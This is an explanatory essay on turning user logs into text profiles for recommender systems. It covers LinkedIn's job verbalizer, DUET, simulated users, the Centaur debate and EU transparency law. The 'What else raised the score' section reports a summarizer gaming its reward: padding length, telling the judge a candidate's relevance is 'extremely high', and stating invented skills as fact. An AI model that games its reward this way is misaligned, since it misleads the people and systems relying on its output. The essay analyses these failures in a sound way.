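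### Three ways to score a summary

The verbalizer is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. It reads about 5,000 tokens on each member, including her profile, her searches and her past responses to job postings, and writes a summary of about 150 tokens. The judge, a larger model with fixed weights, reads the summary and a posting the verbalizer has not seen, and predicts whether the member will apply. The team then checks the prediction against the log.

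The team tried three rewards. The simplest is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

R = 1{ŷ = y},

where y is 1 if the member applied and 0 if she did not, and ŷ is the judge's answer. The second depends on the judge's confidence:

R = (2y − 1) × (log p(yes) − log p(no)).

This is positive when the judge leans the right way, and it grows as the judge becomes more certain, up to a limit of 6. For wrong answers the limit is −4. The third reward asks the judge to rank five jobs at once:

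R = H × NDCG.

Here an application counts as 5, a view as 1 and a skip as 0, and NDCG is higher when jobs with higher values are ranked first. H = −Σ f ln f measures how mixed the member's responses were, where f is the share of the five jobs that received each response.

All three measure accuracy, but each leaves out different information. The first two count both viewing and skipping as not applying, so a posting that a member read twice is scored the same as one she dismissed on sight. The third separates views from skips, but not by much. Suppose she applied for one job, viewed two and skipped two. Under the usual formula for NDCG, a ranking with the application first but both skipped jobs above both viewed ones still scores 0.95, while one with both viewed jobs above the application scores 0.67. The verbalizer therefore gains little by recording what made her open a posting. If the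 engineers had counted a view as 3, the first ranking would have scored 0.89, and they can't determine from the log which value is right.

H also affects whose behaviour counts. It is 1.05 for this list, but only 0.50 for a list with one view and four skips. This weight stays in the advantage because LinkedIn used a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, whereas GenRec's weights at Netflix would cancel out. When all five responses are the same, H is zero and the team removes the list, which is reasonable because it contains no order to learn. But a member who skips everything may be the one LinkedIn understands least, and the verbalizer learns nothing from those lists. To save tokens, the team also leaves out the descriptions of jobs that members skipped. If a nurse keeps skipping jobs whose descriptions mention night shifts, the verbalizer can't learn why.

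### What the training gained

To test the summaries, the team put them into LinkedIn's production model for predicting clicks on jobs, in place of its hand-made text features:

| Text about the member | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hand-made features | 0.743 |
| Summary from a prompted, untrained verbalizer | 0.743 |
| Original text, cut to 750 tokens | 0.747 |
| Summary trained on rankings of five jobs | 0.749 |
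| Summary trained on single jobs, right or wrong | 0.769 |

The second row is the best argument for judging summaries by predictive accuracy. The untrained verbalizer's example summary is fluent and sensible, and a team that chose summaries by reading them might well have adopted it. But in the test, such summaries were no more useful than the features LinkedIn already had.

The best summary's lead over the original text is less impressive than it looks. The 750 tokens of original text are only about 15% of the average input, and the summary may have won by drawing on the rest. The test may also favour one kind of trained summary. Arora and colleagues suspect that the single-job summaries did better because the click model also learned from one job at a time. A click model trained on lists might have done better with the summaries trained on rankings.

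LinkedIn then tested the summaries in job search for two weeks. Compared with the ranker that used hand-made features, the click rate rose by 1.48% and applications by 1.2%, while the ratio of dismissals to applications fell by 1.8%. The lower ratio matters because a ranker could also raise clicks and applications by showing more postings of every kind, including ones that annoy people.

The best summaries for prediction were also fairly faithful to the data. GPT-o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, checked whether the members' data supported each claim and how many of the data sources each summary reflected, and people reviewed its scores:

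| Reward | Accuracy of claims | Coverage of sources | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 89.5% | 80.7% | 94% |
| Confidence | 84.7% | 80.1% | 75% |
| Ranking | 89.0% | 78.7% | 96% |

The 20 LinkedIn employees rated the summaries of themselves at about 4 out of 5, both for factual accuracy and for how well they captured their job-seeking. One employee rated accuracy at 4 and content at 3, and wanted the summary to stress machine learning and play down general data analysis if the target job was in machine learning. Both kinds of experience were presumably real, so the complaint was about emphasis, and the right emphasis depends on which job the person wants next. Employees of a technology company probably have fuller profiles than most LinkedIn members, which makes them easier to summarise.

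### What else raised the score

The verbalizer also learned to write more and more. A longer summary is more likely to contain whatever the judge needs for the next posting, and without any limit the texts grew so fast that the team stopped the training early. Arora and colleagues call this reward hacking, but some of the extra length was useful. With only the first two lines of the best summary, the click model's AUC was 0.747, with three lines it was 0.759, and with the whole summary it was 0.769. But longer texts also cost more to process. Asking for two or three sentences slowed the growth, and a penalty stopped it. Above 150 tokens, the verbalizer loses

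0.00001 × (length − 150)²,

which is 0.1 for a summary of 250 tokens. At about 466 tokens the penalty cancels the whole reward for a correct prediction.

More strangely, the confidence reward produced a summary that hardly describes the person and instead answers the judge's question in advance. In this example, which uses synthetic data, the summary calls a system administrator "highly relevant" to any job in cloud engineering, database administration or system administration, and adds that his relevance score for these jobs is extremely high.

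The formula explains why exaggeration is rewarded. Suppose a member applies for 60% of the cloud jobs he sees. If the summary leads the judge to estimate 60%, the log-odds are 0.405, and the average reward is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.08. If the summary makes the judge almost certain that he will apply, the reward is 6 when he does and −4 when he doesn't, for an average of 2, about 25 times as much. Under log loss, which is close to how the click model itself is trained, the accurate estimate would have scored better, with an average loss of 0.67 against 2.4. So this failure came from a badly designed score, and engineers could avoid it while still judging summaries by predictive accuracy.

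However, all three rewards rose on validation data during training, and the problem showed only when people and GPT-o1 examined the texts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the subject, describes the general problem that a reward model can predict well on its training data and still go wrong on the outputs that optimisation produces. The LinkedIn team had compared its judge with GPT-o1 and found similar performance, but no such check can cover phrases that a verbalizer has not yet produced.

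In another run, the verbalizer ended its summary of a warehouse worker with an unrequested ranked list of four job titles. Arora and colleagues think such lists might make useful features, but they could not verify them for every member. The additions always came in a new paragraph, so the researchers gave any text with more than one paragraph a reward of −1, and the lists disappeared. The rule doesn't penalize a verdict inside the first paragraph, however, and the administrator's summary has only one paragraph.

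The right-or-wrong reward removes most of the incentive for verdicts, because extra confidence doesn't raise the reward once the judge has the right answer. Yet in the example summary from that reward, the administrator viewed some postings without applying, "indicating a cautious approach". He may have been cautious, or the salaries may have been too low, but the reward is the same whichever explanation the summary gives, as long as the judge's answer doesn't change.

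The third habit, adding details that the input doesn't contain, is the hardest to correct. Given only a school employee's current role and education, the verbalizer wrote that her skills included leadership, public speaking and Microsoft Office, and that she was probably looking for work in management or curriculum development. It presented her job goals as a guess but her skills as fact. Arora and colleagues describe this as a benefit because it gives later models more information when a member has provided little.

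Adding an unstated aim to a summary may well improve predictions. Imagine 100 teachers with the same short profile, of whom 70 want to go into school management and 30 want to leave education. A judge guessing from the profile alone might predict the goals of half of them correctly. If "targeting management roles" is added to every summary, the judge will be correct for 70, but the other 30 summaries will include an aim that those teachers never stated and don't have.

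The summary could instead say "has not stated an aim; most teachers with this background seek management roles". The judge could make exactly the same predictions from this sentence, so rewarding accuracy does not favor it, and it is at a slight disadvantage near the length limit. The length penalty and the paragraph rule do not affect the choice. Rewarding evidence for each claim would affect it, but might lose some predictions that the guesses had helped with.

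### A profile for each pair

LinkedIn's verbalizer has to write one summary that works for any posting. Chen and colleagues trained DUET to predict ratings from a profile of the person and a profile of the item. Its verbalizer has more freedom because it receives the person's history and the item's reviews before writing either profile, so the same person can get a different profile for every product.

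The aim is to make the two profiles comparable. If one described a listener as a fan of punk and metal, and the other described an album as polished pop, the model that predicts the rating might miss that they have funk in common. But a verbalizer given information about both the listener and the album can also word the profiles to fit the rating it predicts. In a printed example, DUET describes *Worlds Away*, an album by Pablo Cruise, as "funk-rock" and the listener as having a deep appreciation of funk. Chen and colleagues print two reviews of the album. One calls it "breezy '70s pop" and neither mentions funk, although other reviews may have mentioned it. If the listener liked the album, the matching words help the model predict a high rating whether or not they suit the music.

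Only 29% to 40% of the words in DUET's user profiles also appear in the person's history, depending on the dataset. This is a rough measure of faithfulness, since it counts a fair paraphrase as unsupported and a false sentence made of words from the history as supported. A comparison with TextRank is more informative. This older method builds a profile by copying the most central sentences from a person's history, so it can't invent a preference. On Amazon Books, a model using TextRank profiles predicted the exact rating 59.6% of the time, against 64.4% with DUET, so copying sentences lost fairly little accuracy. The loss was larger for Yelp businesses, at 50.5% against 61.2%.

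Which method is more accurate on books depends on how one counts errors. DUET's average error was 0.46 stars and TextRank's was 0.63. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, was 0.909 for DUET and 0.885 for TextRank. DUET was exactly right more often, but its higher root-mean-square error suggests it made more very large mistakes. DUET's reward counts one error of four stars the same as four errors of one star. A bookshop that mainly wanted to avoid recommending books people would hate might prefer TextRank.

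DUET also did worse for people whose ratings varied. On Amazon Books, it predicted the exact rating 76.6% of the time for the third of cases with the steadiest raters and 49.5% for the third with the most varied. Varied ratings are harder for any system to predict, so the gap isn't necessarily due to flaws in the profiles. But it does mean an average score is most informative about the people who are easiest to describe.

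### What people do and what they say they want

Each of these scores uses recorded behaviour as the right answer. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender at Kuaishou, states this assumption directly when it says that feedback signals "directly reflect real user preferences". Its engineers replaced a learned reward model with real feedback, partly to reduce reward hacking, and the gain in watch time rose from 0.54% to 0.61%. Real feedback prevents a recommender from exploiting a reward model's mistakes, but it doesn't correct for cases where people's behaviour differs from what they want.

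The difference is sometimes modest. *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed thousands of users of a Google video platform. Each saw three videos from their own history and a label that a language model had written for those videos. Over 80% said the label summarised the videos very or extremely closely, and 71% expressed strong interest in seeing more on the topic. These figures are probably somewhat high, because only people who remembered the videos answered, but they suggest that watching is decent evidence of interest for most everyday video. Dissatisfied users' complaints included interests inferred from a few stray views.

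The same system suggested new topics related to each label. When people were shown videos from these new topics, they were 13.6% more likely to watch them than videos from the topics that summarised their history. The ranker showed far fewer videos from the new topics, so it may have picked only the best ones. Still, a topic can predict what someone will watch without describing anything they have watched.

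When Deezer employees rated profiles of their own musical taste, the higher-rated profiles led to only slightly better recommendations, and for one of the three language models there was no clear relationship. Sguerra and colleagues quote a participant who was sad that their profile didn't mention carioca funk or Afrobeat. This person loved both genres but seldom streamed them, mainly because they didn't know how to find good tracks. A profile trained to predict plays would tend to leave out both genres, making the recommender less likely to help the person find such tracks. Sguerra and colleagues suggest writing one profile for the user to read and another for the recommender.

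The gap seems wider on social media. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers compared users' survey answers on 19 basic values with the posts in two feeds. Posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with their values.

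According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), the mismatch appeared mainly in replies, which were only 6.8% of interactions but seemed to have an outsized influence on the feed. People reply to posts that make them angry. The study was observational, so it can't prove that the replies caused the mismatch. X has also changed since then. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said the company had recently given predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend, and that this had greatly reduced the provocative content.

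LinkedIn's feed retriever puts posts that a member commented on in the same history as posts she liked. If a verbalizer writes "engaged with" for both, the text no longer distinguishes an angry reply from a like, and training a model to predict engagement does not penalize that loss.

Two other studies support the general finding, with limits. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a preregistered audit of Twitter (now X), Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) found that ranking by engagement promoted hostile posts that users said made them feel worse. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. But the study also found that ranking by stated preference might strengthen echo chambers, so what people say they want isn't a perfect target either. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in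 News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young adults who had engaged with lower-quality news than they said they wanted. The researchers had excluded people without such a gap, but only four of the 38 who otherwise qualified lacked one.

None of this research covers job applications. Applying takes more effort than clicking, so it is probably better evidence of what someone wants. But people apply for jobs they don't want because they need the money, and don't apply for jobs they would love because they expect to be rejected. A summary that predicts their applications perfectly would describe the first group as interested in the jobs and the second as uninterested.

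### Where accuracy can settle the choice

Measuring predictive accuracy is a good way to expose descriptions that could apply to anyone. *Textual User Taste* (Fazelnia, Gigioli and colleagues, 2026) describes the taste profiles that Spotify writes for millions of listeners. In one test, a language model ranked five tracks, one of which the listener had gone on to play. The played track's mean reciprocal rank was 0.656 with no profile, 0.776 with the listener's own profile and 0.477 with a stranger's. If the profiles had been vague enough to fit any listener, a stranger's would have worked about as well as the listener's own.

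Fazelnia and colleagues point out that predictive accuracy does not make every statement in a profile true. They therefore use seven automatic checks, including one for factual support, and find that scores for factual support and relevance are only weakly correlated (−0.18). Their system also keeps notes that listeners write, such as "more jazz", separate from what it infers from plays. LinkedIn's verbalizer could likewise separate the aims a teacher has stated from those it has inferred.

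Accuracy is a fair way to compare descriptions once engineers have fixed the outcome, the way of counting errors and the model that reads the text. They can use it to reject a fluent summary that adds nothing, or to find that a detail everyone thought trivial is useful. But they have to decide for themselves whether a view should count as 1 or 3, and whether one four-star error is worse than four small ones. Those are judgements about which mistakes matter, the kind philosophers discuss under the name "inductive risk". When two sentences lead to the same predictions, as with the teacher's invented aim and the honest statement that she hasn't given one, engineers have to choose between them on other grounds, such as whether the sentence is true.

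## Can testers and users find out what was left out?

Engineers need evidence that has not passed through the verbalizer to check whether a summary is true or omits something important. Ordinary evaluation often provides none, because the same verbalizer may write the histories that train the preference model, the histories that test it, and the descriptions of the simulated users who try out the finished product.

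Suppose a team builds simulated versions of Ana and Ben using the selection rule that gave them both the same line about four episodes of *Night Ferry*. The two simulated users are identical, so both welcome another thriller and the recommender passes the test. The real Ana might have complained, but the test can't detect that because her description doesn't mention autoplay. Adding a thousand more simulated users would not help if the same rule produced their descriptions.

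### Simulated people and the people they stand for

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they imitated. In 2023, 1,500 people wrote down how they wanted an AI to behave and rated answers from language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The researchers had fine-tuned the second on everyone's ratings together. The third had similar training but also received ten learned vectors for each person, and the fourth received a written description of the person in its prompt. Participants talked to all four in several sessions, on subjects such as their values or emotional wellbeing, and ranked them after each session.

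The researchers then had GPT-4o repeat the experiment in the role of each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details and what they had written about their values and how an AI should behave. In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking them.

The table compares each ranking with the one the participant gave. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and 0 on average for random ones.

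| Source of the ranking | Same favourite | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own scores out of 100 | 68.8% | 0.57 |
| Simulated user, reading the real conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| Simulated user, holding its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| Random guessing | 25% | 0 |

People weren't perfectly consistent with themselves, but the simulated users matched them much less closely. Over all 1,855 sessions, though, the simulated users' estimates of the four models' overall popularity had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the real results, because errors about individuals largely cancel in an average. For example, the simulated users that held their own conversations put the first model on the list in first place 44.9% of the time and the last one only 7.2% of the time. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so no model gained from this overall, but it distorted many individual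 rankings.

The averages were less reliable for the closest comparison. Real people scored the model trained on their own ratings 1.46 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the one trained on everybody's ratings. The simulated users that read the real conversations ranked the two models in the opposite order. A team that relied on these simulated users could have decided that training on each person's own ratings wasn't worth the effort.

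GPT-4o's bias toward the first item on a list would distort its rankings even with a perfect description, so these gaps don't measure what the descriptions left out. The researchers could isolate the effect of the descriptions by giving the same model a fuller account of each person and checking how much the agreement improved. They also found that simulated users mentioned details from their profiles much more than real people mentioned such details, so a simulated user can give too much weight to whatever its description includes.

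Simulated users gave their lowest ranking to the model that had read a similar description of the same person, though one might expect them to favour it. The real people also ranked it last. This may be because its answers were the shortest, and both groups preferred longer ones.

A simulated user's description can also contain very little information. In *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems*, Nair, Wu and Wang (2026) wanted to stop simulated film viewers from repeating titles from their own histories, because the repetition makes them look more accurate than they are. Their system samples up to five titles from a person's Amazon reviews and has a language model write a short summary without naming them. *The Godfather*, *Goodfellas* and *Casino* become a preference for "character-driven crime dramas with moral ambiguity". The model receives only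 titles and years, so someone who gave *Casino* one star could get the same summary as someone who gave it five.

Real people reject nearly half of the films a recommender suggests, while simulated viewers accept most of them. Nair and colleagues therefore score each simulated rejection on qualities such as whether its reasons are clear and fit the viewer's tastes. The language model that gives the score reads the same summary as the simulated viewer, so rejecting a comedy because it lacks moral ambiguity can score high even if the real person loves comedies. They also compare simulated acceptances with people's real ratings, which is a better check on the summary.

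### Cues in a psychology transcript

A dispute in psychology shows how hard it is to tell from a good test score which parts of a text a model used. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict what people would do next in psychology experiments. Centaur learned from Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

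For Centaur, the researchers did the verbalizer's job by transcribing each experiment by hand. They chose experiments that they could turn into text "without a significant loss of information", simplified where they thought it appropriate, and limited each person's session to about 32,768 tokens. They acknowledge that this biases the collection against experiments that can't be expressed in language. For people outside the training data, Centaur's average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised psychological models. This means Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, versus about 57% for the specialised models. But the test transcripts followed the same format as the training transcripts.

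Two critiques questioned whether Centaur's predictions depend on the task description. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) found that Centaur could beat specialised models without any description of the task, by using patterns in people's earlier choices. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with one to always answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks when given only the choices, and on all four when the instructions were missing or false. But it did best with the original transcript on every task.

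Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial cues. The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the transcript that follows it shows someone who often doesn't press J. A model trained to predict that person's choices can do so better by disregarding the instruction. Earlier choices can also be evidence about a person, since some people tend to repeat their choices and others tend to alternate.

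Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the team behind Centaur had not answered its questions about the critique by the time of publication. But Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, have since tested the critics' argument on 27 experiments. They trained their own, smaller models on Psych-101 and then removed parts of the transcripts. Their measure of how much a model retains is

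R = (ln k − loss after removal) / (ln k − original loss),

where k is the number of options and ln k is the loss from random guessing. R is 1 if the removal costs nothing, and 0 if the model does no better than guessing.

| Transcript | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| With what people saw, and the results, replaced by phrases such as "a shape" | −0.12 |
| With little except earlier choices | −0.26 |

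These models therefore depend mainly on what participants saw and on the results of their choices. Instructions matter little, as Liu and Ding found, but earlier choices alone are not enough on average. Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result from choices alone holds for the two sequential tasks they examined, but not across the wider set of tasks.

The negative scores are odd because a model with too little information could avoid them by giving every option the same probability. These models had never trained on transcripts full of placeholders, and probably made confident mistakes on them. The drop in R therefore reflects both lost information and unfamiliar text. Training new models on the reduced transcripts would separate the two effects.

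All of these experiments only remove information from transcripts, so they can show which cues a model uses but not which useful cues the transcribers left out. Response times may be one such cue. Binz and colleagues gathered nearly 4 million of them and found that Centaur's uncertainty helped explain how long people took. Adding the times to the transcripts would show whether a hesitation also helps predict the next choice.

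Predicting the next step in a real transcript is also easier than simulating a person, because a simulation has to continue from its own earlier choices. Binz and colleagues ran such simulations with their model, Centaur, on three tasks, and the results resembled human behaviour. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in some runs of one task, Centaur never adapted after the rewards reversed. Engineers using a model as a simulated user should therefore test it in that role.

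### Three tests on Ana and Ben

A developer who has the full logs can look for omissions more directly, for example by checking whether any people known to have different preferences have identical verbalized histories. The evidence that their preferences differ has to come from outside the text, such as from asking viewers the next day whether they would like more of the same. Ana answers no and Ben answers yes, but their verbalized histories are identical.

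Long histories rarely match exactly, so the developer should also measure how well a model can tell such people apart. In the earlier example of 100 viewers with the same line, 62 would endorse more of the same and 38 would not. Suppose a model is shown one random person from each group and has to say which is which. With only the shared line, it would have to guess and would be right half the time, but with the autoplay field it would be right about 86% of the time. The difference between these figures measures what the verbalizer has lost.

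Testers can use ratings instead of a survey to find suitable people. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) grouped people who had bought the same product at about the same time but liked it to different degrees. They subtracted each person's average rating, so that four stars from a harsh critic counts for more than four stars from someone who usually gives five. The best of 19 language models, all now old, ranked the people in each group with an average τ of only 0.18. But by default each model received just a profile and four past purchases per person, so either the model or the text it was given could explain the low score. Repeating the test with full histories would help show which.

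Asking users the next day is still too early for some outcomes. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompted people to rate a conversation with an AI assistant, and to rate it again after a related event such as a booking confirmation. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 conversations received a second rating. When people revised their trust in an answer, they usually lowered it. The sample is tiny, but two users whose logs look identical could well give different ratings a few days later.

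A search may find two people who have the same text but give different answers. If their logs differ, the verbalizer has lost something that may matter. If their full logs also match, the developer needs to improve the logging. Finding no such pairs proves little, because the search covers only the differences that somebody thought to ask about.

The developer can also restore one kind of information that the verbalizer drops, and retrain the preference model. Ana's and Ben's lines might become:

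```
Friday night: watched 4 episodes of Night Ferry (crime thriller), autoplay.
Friday night: watched 4 episodes of Night Ferry (crime thriller), selected.
```

Retraining matters because a model may handle an unfamiliar field badly, as Oh and Gobet's negative scores suggest. The test also needs a control model, trained on text in which the last word comes from a randomly chosen viewer. The two training texts then have the same length and format, but only one correctly records how the episodes started. LinkedIn's test of ignored posts lacked such a control. If the model trained with the true field outperforms the control by more than training runs usually differ, the field is informative.

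The result depends on which outcome the developer measures. In the earlier example, restoring the field would halve the error for endorsement but leave the error for next plays unchanged. As with timestamps, a disappointing result may also come from the model rather than the field. Restoring one piece of information at a time can also miss pieces that matter in combination. Ana's six-minute documentary and her thumbs down may each reveal little, but together with the autoplay field they suggest a viewer who rejected two programmes and then stopped choosing.

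The remaining test builds on the earlier suggestion to write the same logs in two defensible ways. The developer trains a model on each version and checks which viewers the two models make different predictions about. The table shows possible predictions of whether the 100 viewers would endorse more of the same. In the last row, the model can often, but not always, infer autoplay from the episode times.

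| Verbalizer | Ana's group | Ben's group | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line for the binge | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One line with the autoplay field | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Four lines with times, no autoplay field | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The average prediction is the same in every row, but for Ana the choice of verbalizer changes the prediction by as much as 42 points. Here too, the developer should train several copies on the same text to find out how much predictions vary by chance. The developer can then check the full logs of the people whose predictions changed most for anything they may have in common, such as sharing an account or rarely rating anything.

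This test doesn't require anyone to know what Ana wants, so it is a good way to decide whom to survey. For the same reason, it can't show which description is right. It also can't detect an omission that all the verbalizers share, because their descriptions would still agree. For example, all three versions in the table could leave out Ana's thumbs down.

### When the person reads the profile

Only someone with the raw logs can run these tests, but the person a profile describes may know what is missing without seeing the logs. Radlinski and colleagues argued in 2022 for *scrutable* written profiles, meaning ones that people can read and correct. Ana could delete "enjoys" from the sentence "This user enjoys dark crime thrillers" and add that the episodes started by themselves.

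Reading a profile is a better check on false statements than on missing ones. Ana can recognise at once that "enjoys" is wrong, but to notice that her thumbs down is missing, she has to remember giving it and expect the profile to mention it.

Kirk and colleagues showed participants their own 2023 statements about how an AI should behave. Although 92.0% agreed that their statement still reflected their preferences, 46.8% edited it when given the chance, so at least 38% did both. Some of these edits may only have improved the wording. But the share of participants who asked for personalised guidance in their statements rose from 42.2% to 49.8%, which suggests that some added a wish that had been missing. A summary can therefore score well when people are surveyed on whether it is accurate, as in LinkedIn's survey of its staff, even if those people would still want to add to it.

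These participants were revising their own words, which may have been easier than spotting gaps in a program's summary of their behaviour. An experiment could test how well people spot such gaps. Researchers would write profiles of people's viewing, remove one strong interest from half the profiles, add one false interest to the other half, and count how often people corrected each kind of error. People would probably correct the false interests more often.

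An edit also has to affect the recommendations. PRISM-X didn't test this, because the personalised prompts used the statements from 2023. If a ranker receives the history as well as the profile, Ana could delete the sentence about thrillers and still get thrillers because of the line about *Night Ferry* in her history. A system that keeps rewriting the profile from the latest events, as *KVUse* does, might put the sentence back after her next binge. Spotify keeps listeners' notes separate from inferred tastes, which makes it easier to preserve a correction.

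People seem to want this sort of control. In PRISM-X, methods that rely on what users say or rate scored 74.2 out of 100 for acceptability, while methods that infer preferences from other data scored 52.5.

### Claims that cite their evidence

Ana could correct her profile more easily if each statement came with the events behind it. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* trains a language model to write such profiles by grouping the memories from a person's daily logs into several personas, each with a label, descriptions and a list of supporting memories. A second language model judges whether the listed memories support the label and descriptions. For Ana, a persona labelled "crime thriller fan" could cite the evening with *Night Ferry*, and the judge would probably accept it. Her thumbs down would not count against the label, because the judge checks it only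 against the memories the persona cites.

The training reward includes one check on omissions, *coverage*, which is the share of memories that at least one persona cites. But coverage of 70% earns the same credit as 100%, so a model given 20 memories can ignore six without losing credit. Coverage also applies only to the memories, which another language model has already summarised from the log, so anything missing from those summaries doesn't lower the score.

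*Reasoning with Evidence, Not Merely Rationales* tests whether the cited evidence affects the model. Its system turns a person's reviews into a "preference proof", a short list of what they prefer or avoid, with the reviews that support each claim. In the paper's example, the list cites a shopper's five-star review to show that she prefers comfortable headphones and her two-star review to show that she avoids short battery life. It leaves out her third review, which praises a headset's microphone.

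During training, the system hides the comfort review and measures how much less likely the model is to make the claim about comfort. Hiding the microphone review should have a smaller effect. The system also deletes the claim about comfort and measures how far the right product falls relative to others. A shopper could delete the same claim, so this is close to a test of whether edits work. The recommender receives only the claims and the reviews they cite, so it can't use the rest of the shopper's history to make up for a deleted claim.

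Both checks start from a claim, so an omission leaves them nothing to check. If the shopper wants a headset for work calls, the microphone review may be the most useful of the three, but the recommender will never receive it. According to the paper, the system doesn't assume that uncited reviews are irrelevant.

Another part of the training does respond to omissions. It compares the ranking that the model produces from the claims and cited reviews with the one it produces from the full history, and penalises differences. Developers could use the same comparison to check a profile. If Ana's profile and her full log lead to very different recommendations, the profile has probably left something out. But the comparison covers only what the ranker predicts, so if the ranker predicts plays, the comparison might not reveal that the autoplay field was missing.

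People can also check a profile by starting from the log and asking which statement accounts for each event. This is easy for Ana's six events. With 10,000 events, somebody would first have to group them, which would require another verbalizer.

### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters.

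Article 27 doesn't mention how a platform prepares its data. A platform could probably comply by stating that it uses the posts a member has liked or commented on, without adding that it drops the ones she scrolled past. A selection rule with a large effect on recommendations is arguably a significant criterion itself, but the platform is the first to decide whether it is. The explanation is also general, so it wouldn't show a member her own profile.

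Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, and regulators can require them to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. That explanation could cover selection rules, but it goes to regulators, not users. These duties apply to LinkedIn. Netflix probably falls outside even Article 27, because the Act defines online platforms as services that distribute content on behalf of their users, and Netflix chooses its own catalogue.

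The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, may be more useful to Ana. It lets people see the personal data a company holds about them, which would very likely include a text profile. Article 16 also gives them the right to have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. It is less clear how far this right covers a company's inferences than facts such as an address. Ana would also have to notice the gap before she could ask anyone to fill it. A note beside her profile, stating that it omits dislikes and any play shorter than ten minutes, would help her find the gap.
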